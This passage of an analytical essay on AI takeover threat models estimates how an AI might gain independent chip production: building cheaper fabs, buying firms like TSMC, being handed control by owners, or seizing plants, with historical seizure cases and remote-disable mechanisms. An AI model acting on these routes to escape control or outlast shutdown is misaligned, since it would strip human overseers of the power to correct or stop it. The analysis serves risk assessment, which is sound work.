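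The danger is greater if people build the seed themselves and realize only later that they have lost control of it. At the lower rate, a $100 billion seed would grow to about $330 billion after two years and $1.1 trillion after four. It would be impossible to hide, but it would look like a very successful business to its owners.

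## Cheaper ways to make chips

An AI that built its own machines with cheap robot labor might pay about $9 billion for the reference fab instead of $30 billion. It could cut the cost tenfold only by making far fewer chips or chips of a much older generation. Several companies are developing small fabs and new ways to print chips, but none has made a modern AI processor.

### Where the $30 billion goes

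For each dollar of sales, ASML spends about 50 cents on making its machines and 15 cents on research. The other 35 cents cover overheads, taxes and profit. Applied Materials and Lam Research divide their revenue similarly, so the same split is a fair guess for all $22.5 billion of machines in the reference fab. Parts suppliers also make a profit, and about half of the remaining cost probably goes to wages. The figures for the building are even rougher.

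| | Machines | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, parts and factory time | $5 billion | $3.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Labor | $5 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Profit, taxes and overheads | $9 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Research | $3.5 billion | None | $3.5 billion |
| Total | $22.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $30 billion |

An AI that made the machines itself would avoid the $10 billion of profit, taxes and overheads. It would also avoid the $3.5 billion charge for past research, but it would first need the designs, and repeating the research could cost far more. If robots also did all the work for a tenth of what people cost, labor would fall to $0.8 billion and the fab would cost $9.3 billion.

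An AI that bought its machines would save much less, because the manufacturers would charge the same price. Robots could cut the cost of the building by only about $4 billion, even if no contractor made a profit.

The $8.5 billion is the hardest part to reduce. At the prices used earlier, the steel, aluminum, copper and magnets in the fab cost only about $140 million. Most of the rest pays for precise parts and for time on the machines that make them. To build the whole fab for $3 billion, an AI would have to cut these costs by about three-quarters, which would require a different kind of fab.

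### Smaller fabs

A fab with a tenth of the usual output needs about a fifth of the investment, according to an old estimate in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. Investment falls less than output because every step still needs a machine, and most machines are much faster than a small fab requires. Redesigning the process could halve the remaining investment, according to the same magazine.

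By this estimate, a version of the reference fab with 2,000 wafer starts per month would cost about $6 billion, or $3 billion after a redesign. It could still replace the processors in more than three gigawatts of data centers. The cost per wafer of capacity would be the same as before, which matters to a company that sells chips but not to an AI that needs only a few. The actual cost would probably be higher than this estimate, because modern processes have more steps and need more kinds of machines.

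Japan's Minimal Fab uses wafers 12.5 millimeters across and machines about 30 centimeters wide. Sealed capsules keep dust off the wafers, so the building doesn't need a clean room. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) sets a target of a thousandth of the investment in a conventional fab. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million and an output of about 500,000 chips a year.

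Minimal Fab chips are very simple. In 2021 the Japanese company Yokogawa, which sells the system, made a circuit for Japan's space agency with about 1,000 transistors, all of which worked, according to Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*. Each chip in an Nvidia Blackwell processor has about 100 billion transistors and covers seven times the area of a Minimal Fab wafer. Shen reports in *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* that Japan's government has since revived the technology to train chip workers.

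The American startup Fab2, formerly Atomic Semi, wants to mass-produce small fabs. It designs and builds all its own tools, including pumps, valves and lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. That would make it more self-sufficient than TSMC, which buys its machines. Fab2 has about 84 employees and has opened a research and production site in Austin. The best public evidence for its approach is still the chips with 300-nanometer features that its co-founder Sam Zeloof made in a garage as a teenager. Fab2 draws patterns with electron beams, which are too slow for high-volume production.

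Features of 300 nanometers are about the size of those in mid-1990s processors. Fabs like these could eventually make the chips that control a robot's motors, but not the ones that run its AI.

### Nanoimprint and X-rays

Canon's nanoimprint machines press a patterned mask into a soft layer on the wafer. LaPedus reports in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that the machines need no EUV light or mirrors and can print features of 15 nanometers or less. They stamp one area at a time, which makes them slower than optical machines. Their main weakness is lining up one layer with the next, so chipmakers use them mostly for niche products.

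The Chinese startup Prinano says nanoimprint cuts the cost of making photonic chips, which process light, by 90 percent (Uko (2026), in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Photonic chips have larger features and fewer layers than processors, so the claim is weak evidence about the cost of AI chips.

Substrate, an American startup, prints chip patterns with X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. It says it will make leading-edge wafers for about $10,000 each by the end of the decade, when it expects competing wafers to cost $100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle accelerators*. So far it has shown images of lines 12 nanometers wide, which it printed with help from U.S. national laboratories.

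In *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025), SemiAnalysis calculated that even on the most favorable assumptions, Substrate's technology would make a wafer 25 percent cheaper, not 90 percent. Substrate's stated alignment error is 1.6 nanometers, compared with about 0.9 for ASML's newest machines. SemiAnalysis expects volume production around the end of the decade at the earliest. It has worked with Substrate since 2022, so it had little reason to be harsh. The industry has also considered and rejected X-ray lithography twice before, according to *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*.

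Cheaper lithography cannot save much on its own, because EUV machines make up only about 6 percent of the reference fab's cost. Patel and colleagues put the price of Substrate's X-ray lithography machine at very roughly $40 million. Replacing seven EUV machines with Substrate's at that price would save $1.6 billion. A closed industry could save more because it would not need to copy ASML's optics, but it would have to build a particle accelerator to produce the X-rays.

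Another American startup, xLight, is raising $350 million for a new EUV light source, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026). Its particle accelerator would supply light to up to 20 scanners, but the scanners would still come from ASML.

### Warehouses full of electron-beam machines

Electron-beam machines draw patterns directly on the wafer, without a mask or EUV mirrors, and some can draw features smaller than 5 nanometers. But a single beam has to draw every line in turn, while an EUV machine prints a whole chip in one exposure.

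The discussion under *Foom and Doom*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, includes the argument that this slowness would not stop an AI rebuilding industry after people had died. Electron-beam machines are much easier to build than EUV machines, so the AI could fill square kilometers of warehouses with millions of them. Companies don't do this because the chips would cost more than anyone would pay.

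The MBX, a new machine from the American company Multibeam, makes it possible to test the argument. Each machine has up to three writing chambers and can draw with about 18 beams at once. Each chamber typically processes one or two wafers an hour and can draw dense lines 50 nanometers wide, according to Multibeam's *Our Products*. Multibeam sells the MBX mainly for packaging and specialized chips. Multibeam (2026) announced that a Taiwanese university has ordered one for delivery in 2027.

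The reference fab needs 500,000 EUV exposures a month. If a chamber processes 1.5 wafers an hour while running but is idle or under repair half the time, it can write about 550 layers a month. The fab would need about 900 chambers, and they would draw 50-nanometer lines, while EUV can print 13-nanometer lines.

Finer lines take longer to write. If every dot in the pattern needs the same number of electrons, the time rises with the square of the fineness, which here means about 15-fold. Under Tennant's law, a rule of thumb from real machines, writing speed is proportional to the fifth power of feature size, so the work would take about 840 times as long.

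Multibeam doesn't publish a price or power use, so the table assumes $1 million and 10 kilowatts per chamber. Reaching that price would probably require mass production. The last two rows cover only making the chips needed to keep one gigawatt of data centers running, which takes about 30,000 exposures a month.

| Output and rule | Chambers | Cost | Power | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fab, square rule | 13,500 | $14 billion | 135 MW | 0.2 km² |
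| Reference fab, Tennant's law | 770,000 | $770 billion | 7.7 GW | 13 km² |
| One gigawatt of chips, square rule | 810 | $0.8 billion | 8 MW | 0.01 km² |
| One gigawatt of chips, Tennant's law | 46,000 | $46 billion | 460 MW | 0.75 km² |

Tennant's law implies that matching the reference fab would be prohibitively expensive. A small industry could be more practical. Its 46,000 chambers would cost $46 billion at $1 million each, which is within the $22–71 billion range for the cost of learning to make EUV machines. At $10 million each, they would cost $460 billion.

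Alignment is a harder problem than cost. The MBX's error can reach 30 percent of the line width, or 15 nanometers for a 50-nanometer line, while a leading-edge chip allows about one nanometer. Different chambers would also write different layers of the same wafer, so all of them would have to match, which would get harder as machines were added. The AI would still need machines to coat, etch and inspect the wafers, and these cost far more than the EUV machines it had replaced.

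### Older chips

A fab for 28-nanometer chips, a generation that dates from 2011, doesn't need EUV machines. TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, Japan, and Dresden, Germany, which make 28-nanometer and slightly newer chips, cost roughly $160–290 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. A 28-nanometer fab that starts 20,000 wafers per month might therefore cost $5 billion, a sixth as much as the reference fab.

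But each wafer would provide much less computing. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometer graphics chip had about 13 million transistors per square millimeter, while Blackwell has about 130 million. If computing per wafer falls in proportion to transistor density, the older fab costs 1.7 times as much per unit of computing. Each calculation would also use perhaps 5 to 10 times as much electricity.

The next table compares the cost of matching the computing of a modern one-gigawatt site. It leaves out memory and servers.

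| | Leading edge | 28 nanometers |
|---|---|---|
| Fab capacity used for replacements | 3% | 28% |
| Power needed | 1 GW | 5–10 GW |
| Fab | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $14 billion | $70–140 billion |
| Gas plant | $4 billion | $22–44 billion |
| Total | $48 billion | $97–189 billion |

Older chips are therefore poor value for an AI that needs as much computing as a modern data center provides. They make more sense for an AI that could manage with a tenth to a fifth as much, perhaps by using more efficient software. Such an AI could keep a one-gigawatt site, save $25 billion on the fab and avoid EUV.

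Older chip technology is also easier to get. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that almost any country can obtain chip technology that is about ten years old, because the trade secrets have spread and the equipment is for sale. But China began producing its own immersion lithography machines only in July 2026, and they still need testing in mass production. Proven immersion machines can also make 7-nanometer chips, which would recover much of the lost computing power, but each wafer would cost more.

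### How far AI could speed up chipmaking

An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States made the forecast mentioned earlier, that even very capable AI would speed up growth in chip production by only 20 to 30 percent. The engineer estimated that an AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in advanced chipmaking capacity from 14 percent a year to 17–18 percent. If that lasted ten years, capacity would be about five times today's level instead of 3.7 times.

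The engineer's argument depends largely on waiting times. An EUV machine takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and new equipment needs weeks or months of test runs. Raising the yield of a new process takes one to two years, because a change in one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later and some faults appear only at full production. Nobody can simulate all these effects accurately, so engineers have to run real wafers. Humanoid robots would add little, since modern fabs already automate almost everything except repairs.

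The engineer calls the 20–30 percent figure a guess, and it covers only the next two or three years. The estimate is most convincing about machine deliveries, which better software can't speed up much. It is about growth in output, so it doesn't rule out a cheaper kind of fab.

There is little public evidence from 2026 that AI makes chip production faster or cheaper. Normal Computing, a startup working on the cost and power use of AI chips, raised $50 million from Samsung's venture fund in March (Goldman, 2026, *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*), but the funding doesn't show that its technology works. Google has reportedly used AI to shorten the wires on one of its chips by 6.2 percent. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* predicts that such gains will be limited because no known method can quickly find the perfect layout for a large chip, but this is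 a weak objection because designers only need a good layout. A better layout would provide more computing per wafer but would not make the fab cheaper.

AI could help more by planning experiments, since a fab has time for only about four rounds a year. Multibeam says its machine can draw many versions of a device on one wafer. If each of the 60 large chips on a wafer had a different pattern, four wafers could test 240 patterns instead of four. This wouldn't help test changes to steps such as etching, which treat the whole wafer alike. An AI that chose its experiments well might also need fewer rounds. If a process normally took eight rounds to reach a good yield, halving that would save a year.

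Raising the yield from 50 to 80 percent would give the reference fab 60 percent more working chips with no new machines. The fab could make this improvement only once.

### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing could make chips without conventional fabs. Drexler proposed in the 1980s that tiny machines could build products, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules one at a time. Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself, and researchers have used microscopes to move single atoms, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine of the kind Drexler described. Without a working design, nobody can estimate what it would cost to develop one or how long it would take. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* suggests that even if someone built one, its chips might be better than today's but not cheaper.

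## Taking over factories that already exist

An AI could also become independent by gaining control of existing plants instead of building new ones. It could buy the companies that own the plants, run the plants on their owners' behalf, or seize them. Buying TSMC would cost about $1.85 trillion, 15 times the middle estimate for building its own production. Running plants for their owners would cost the AI nothing. Seizing plants would cost little at first, but seized factories have often lost much of their output because workers left or suppliers stopped deliveries.

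### The price of a company and the value of its plant

TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) put the company's plant and equipment at NT$4.3 trillion, or about $135 billion at the exchange rate used in its quarterly results (TSMC, 2026). On December 1 the stock market valued the whole company at NT$59.13 trillion, almost 14 times as much (鉅亨網, *台積電 2330*).

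The gap is wider for ASML, which was worth about $700 billion in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch company ASML is $300bn from a trillion*). Unitree's value comes from its share sale this year, and the figures for Ford are approximate.

| Company | Market value | Plant and equipment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $1.85 trillion (December 2026) | $135 billion | 14 |
| ASML | $700 billion (July 2026) | $9 billion | 77 |
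| Unitree | $8.8 billion (2026 listing) | $0.14 billion | 62 |
| Ford | $40 billion (end of 2024) | $40 billion | 1 |

Investors in the first three companies are paying mainly for future profits, which depend on designs, skilled staff and a lack of competitors. The ratios overstate the premium somewhat, because the plant figures are after depreciation and new plant would cost more. Even so, ASML's price is about 13 times the $54 billion estimated earlier for learning to make its machines. A buyer would get working knowledge immediately instead of after a decade or more, but would still depend on Zeiss and hundreds of other suppliers for parts.

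The buyer of a company can also resell it. TSMC earned about $40 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that rate its owner would receive about 4 percent of the purchase price each year. The difficulty is raising the money. Only six companies in the world were worth more than TSMC in mid-November, according to 三立新聞網's *全球50大企業洗牌！輝達遭微軟超車跌第3 台積電被這家擠下退居第7* (2026).

Single plants can be much cheaper, especially if their owners have failed or changed their plans. Tesla bought its car factory in Fremont, California, for $42 million in 2010, after General Motors and Toyota had stopped using it. Texas Instruments paid $900 million in 2021 for a memory fab in Utah that Micron no longer wanted, and began making its own chips there about 14 months after completing the purchase. Those chips use technology from before 2010, so the fab could not supply an AI data center. TSMC's customers want more chips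 than it can make, so nobody is likely to sell a leading-edge fab at such a discount.

### Control without full ownership

A buyer needs enough votes to choose a company's directors, which usually takes far less than all of its shares. If the owners of 70 percent of the shares vote at a meeting, anyone with slightly more than 35 percent can win. For TSMC that would still cost about $650 billion, not counting the premium buyers usually pay for large stakes.

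Other arrangements give investors control with even less ownership. The Ford family has 40 percent of the votes at Ford with about 2 percent of the stock, because its shares carry extra votes. A buyer can also control a manufacturer after paying for only 26 percent of it, by owning 51 percent of a holding company that owns 51 percent of the manufacturer. Since the law does not let an AI own shares, a person or company would have to hold them for it and could refuse to follow its instructions.

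Companies and governments can block or restrict a buyer they distrust. A Dutch foundation has the right to buy enough special shares in ASML to cast about half the votes if a hostile bidder appears. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for about $15 billion in 2025, the American government demanded a "golden share" that lets the president veto some decisions, including plant closures. Owning TSMC also would not oblige its more than 80,000 employees to stay, or ASML to keep repairing TSMC's machines.

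### When owners hand over the controls

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, doubts that an AI would have to seize factories. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he described a rich company with a superintelligent AI that buys car factories, or partners with their owners, and converts them to make products such as mining and construction robots, machine tools and ore-processing equipment. At first the company would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones under the AI's direction. Kokotajlo expects rivalry between the United States and China to push both governments to allow this, because each would fear soon losing a war to the other's robots and weapons.

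Davidson and Hadshar make a similar argument in *The Industrial Explosion*. They think cheap physical labor could end hunger and give everyone the comforts of the very rich, and that rival states would want the military technology it made possible. They also note that faster industrial expansion would let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

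On this view, the owners pay the whole cost of industry, so that cost gives people no protection. But the argument assumes that owners would let the AI decide what to buy and build, let robots do the physical work, and keep no effective way to take back control. Profit gives owners good reason to do the first two but little reason to give up the means of taking back control. Keeping 500 people who could run a fab or shut it down, at $200,000 a year each, would cost its owner $100 million a year, a third of 1 percent of what the reference fab cost to build.

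Owners might not bother to keep people who can do the work, or those people might gradually forget how. In a race, owners might also remove human checks that slowed production. But they would gain little by replacing the last workers in a fab, where labor is less than 2 percent of the cost of processing a wafer. An AI could therefore be making most of a fab's decisions years before the fab could operate without people. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people may choose not to automate all physical work.

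Factories with different owners might also end up under the same controller. Kokotajlo expects one to five companies to have the best AI, each running perhaps a million copies of one to three systems, so that about ten "minds" decide almost everything. A utility, a robot maker and a chipmaker could each hand over its own plants to copies of the same system. If those copies shared a goal, they would together control most of a supply chain, even though no owner had intended to give up more than its own part.

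### What happened to seized factories

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union removed roughly 30 percent of the industrial capacity in its zone of Germany as reparations. Much of the machinery rusted beside railway lines, because crews had packed it in a hurry and the places receiving it had no buildings ready. In 1946 the Soviet authorities instead took over about 200 large plants where they stood. German workers stayed on, and the plants supplied the Soviet Union for years.

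In June 1945, American troops took about 80 Zeiss managers and scientists west, shortly before Soviet forces occupied the company's home city of Jena. The Soviets later removed most of the machines and more than 200 other specialists. The group in the west started again in Oberkochen, where Zeiss now makes mirrors for EUV machines. In Kyiv, a Soviet factory made copies of a Zeiss camera for decades using Zeiss tooling and training. Production survived in both places because experienced people had moved there.

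Manchuria, in northeastern China, fared worse. Soviet troops stripped the factories and power plants that Japan had built there. Edwin Pauley, who led an American mission to the region in 1946, valued the equipment taken at $858 million, less than half of the total damage of about $2 billion. Electricity capacity had fallen by 71 percent, and mines flooded when their pumps lost power.

Western companies gave up many Russian factories after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some sold for a token price, as Renault did when it gave up its majority stake in AvtoVAZ, the country's largest carmaker, for one ruble. The state took control of others, including the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg in 2023. Russian car production fell from about 1.4 million in 2021 to 450,000 in 2022, and by 2024 it had recovered to only a little over half its 2021 level. When AvtoVAZ restarted its lines, it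 built cars without airbags or antilock brakes because it could not get the parts. Renault's former plant in Moscow began assembling cars from Chinese kits. Weak demand and sanctions also hurt factories that had not changed hands, so the change of ownership explains only part of the fall. The dairies and breweries kept running because their staff stayed and most of their ingredients were available in Russia.

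The closest case to an AI's problem is Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over the company's major decisions, and a court suspended its Chinese chief executive a week later. Nexperia's European fabs kept making wafers, but about 70 percent of the chips made in Europe went to China for packaging, and China blocked exports of the finished chips. Honda halted a plant in Mexico for lack of parts that cost a few cents each. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China began allowing some exports, but the dispute between the company's European and Chinese sides continued.

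| Case | What happened to output | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| German plants moved east | Much of the machinery never worked again | Poor packing, no buildings ready |
| German plants left in place | Continued | Workers and suppliers stayed |
| Manchuria | Electricity capacity fell 71% | Removal of key equipment |
| Russian car plants | Fell by about two-thirds in a year | Missing parts, weak demand |
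| Russian breweries and dairies | Continued | Local staff and ingredients |
| Nexperia | Wafers continued, but deliveries of finished chips collapsed | Packaging was in China |

Governments with large human workforces carried out all these takeovers, and in most cases the workers had little reason to resist. An openly hostile AI would probably get less cooperation.

### Machines that can be switched off from abroad

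The makers of advanced chipmaking machines may be able to disable them after a factory is seized. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The companies have not explained publicly how this would work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's fabs inoperable because they rely on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software.

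Remote disabling is a stronger defense against an army than against an AI that the owners trust, because they would see no reason to shut the factory down. A mistaken shutdown would also be expensive, since a stopped fab can lose months of unfinished wafers. If it were unclear whether the AI was a threat, executives and officials might hesitate until the AI had other sources of chips.

### Refitting car plants

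American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and supplied about a fifth of the country's war production. Cadillac delivered its first light tank 55 days after its last car. The tank used Cadillac engines and transmissions, so the company already knew how to make the hardest parts. Ford had more trouble with bombers. It began building a new plant for them at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941 but did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944.

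The war also made production grow faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that the annual growth of American tank output rose from about 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold, and that of fighter planes from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber had almost no existing plants to convert, and building that industry took four years even with large sums of government money.

Denain and Rivière allow 6 to 10 months to refit an American car plant, which is longer than Cadillac's refit took but far less than the two years or more it takes to build a new plant. Ford converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from gasoline to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. In China, a refit would save little time because building a new factory takes about as long.

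The Louisville plant covers three million square feet. At 0.09 robots per square foot, it could assemble about 270,000 humanoids a year, enough to keep the reference base at a million robots if each lasted four years. American plants make roughly ten million cars and trucks a year, so converting all of them might provide room to assemble about nine million humanoids a year. A shortage of precision reducers would limit production long before that. Car plants cut many transmission gears, but most would need new machines to reach the accuracy that robot joints require.

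Taking over existing factories would also let a fast-growing industry postpone a large early expense. *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the cost over many years. Suppose a $100 million factory lasts ten years, adding $10 million a year to the cost of its robots. An industry that doubled every year would have to pay the full $100 million for a second factory in the first year. Captured factories would delay this expense, though not for long in a fast-growing economy. Binder's model suggests that reusing old buildings for parts would save a few months at most.

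### Building compared with capture

| | New building | Purchase | Delegation | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $121 billion for own production | $1.85 trillion for TSMC, far less for an unwanted plant | Owners pay | Little at first |
| Time | About 3.5 years for a first fab | Months or years, including approvals | Depends on how fast owners automate | Immediate, but output may stop |
| Visibility | High | High | High, but people approve | Impossible to miss |
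| Main weakness | Suppliers of machines and materials | Staff, suppliers and governments | Owners may change their minds | Staff and suppliers may stop helping |
| Human workers at the start | Thousands of builders | Existing staff | Existing staff, then fewer | Existing staff, if they stay |

Delegation is the cheapest route for an AI, and the publicity does the AI no harm. But it also gives the AI the least control, since the owners decide what to automate and when. Purchase makes sense for car plants and older fabs but is a poor way to get leading-edge chips. Unlike any form of capture, new construction lets the builder design a plant for robots from the start, whereas existing plants are full of valves, ladders and cramped spaces meant for people. The routes are also easy to combine. For example, an AI in charge of a company could buy an old car plant, refit it, and build a new fab next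 door with the company's money.

People who doubt that capture would work argue that a fab would soon stop without its staff and suppliers. They are almost certainly right about a sudden seizure in 2026. Russian carmakers lost most of their output even with their workers still in place, and a fab is far more delicate than a car plant. It needs regular repairs by ASML's engineers and steady deliveries of chemicals, including resist, which soon expires. Cotra guesses that AI now also depends on tens of millions of people outside the fab.

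But an AI maintaining only one gigawatt of data centers would not need the whole fab. On the earlier assumptions, one of the reference fab's seven EUV machines could print enough wafers in less than half of each month, leaving the other six for spare parts. This would not help with parts that wear out in every machine, or with chemicals that spoil in storage. If the AI had electricity and could repair the rest of the site, it could also survive a long stoppage, because half of its chips might last six and a half years by the earlier estimate. That would give it some years to learn to restart the fab, though it might fail.

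The reply is much weaker if an AI seizes the factories after years of delegation. By then the owners might have installed robots that could do the repairs, trained the AI on the specialists' work, and stockpiled parts in case of a war or a trade dispute. Taiwan would be sensible to prepare a fab to run for three years without deliveries, but those preparations would help an AI that seized the fab just as much.
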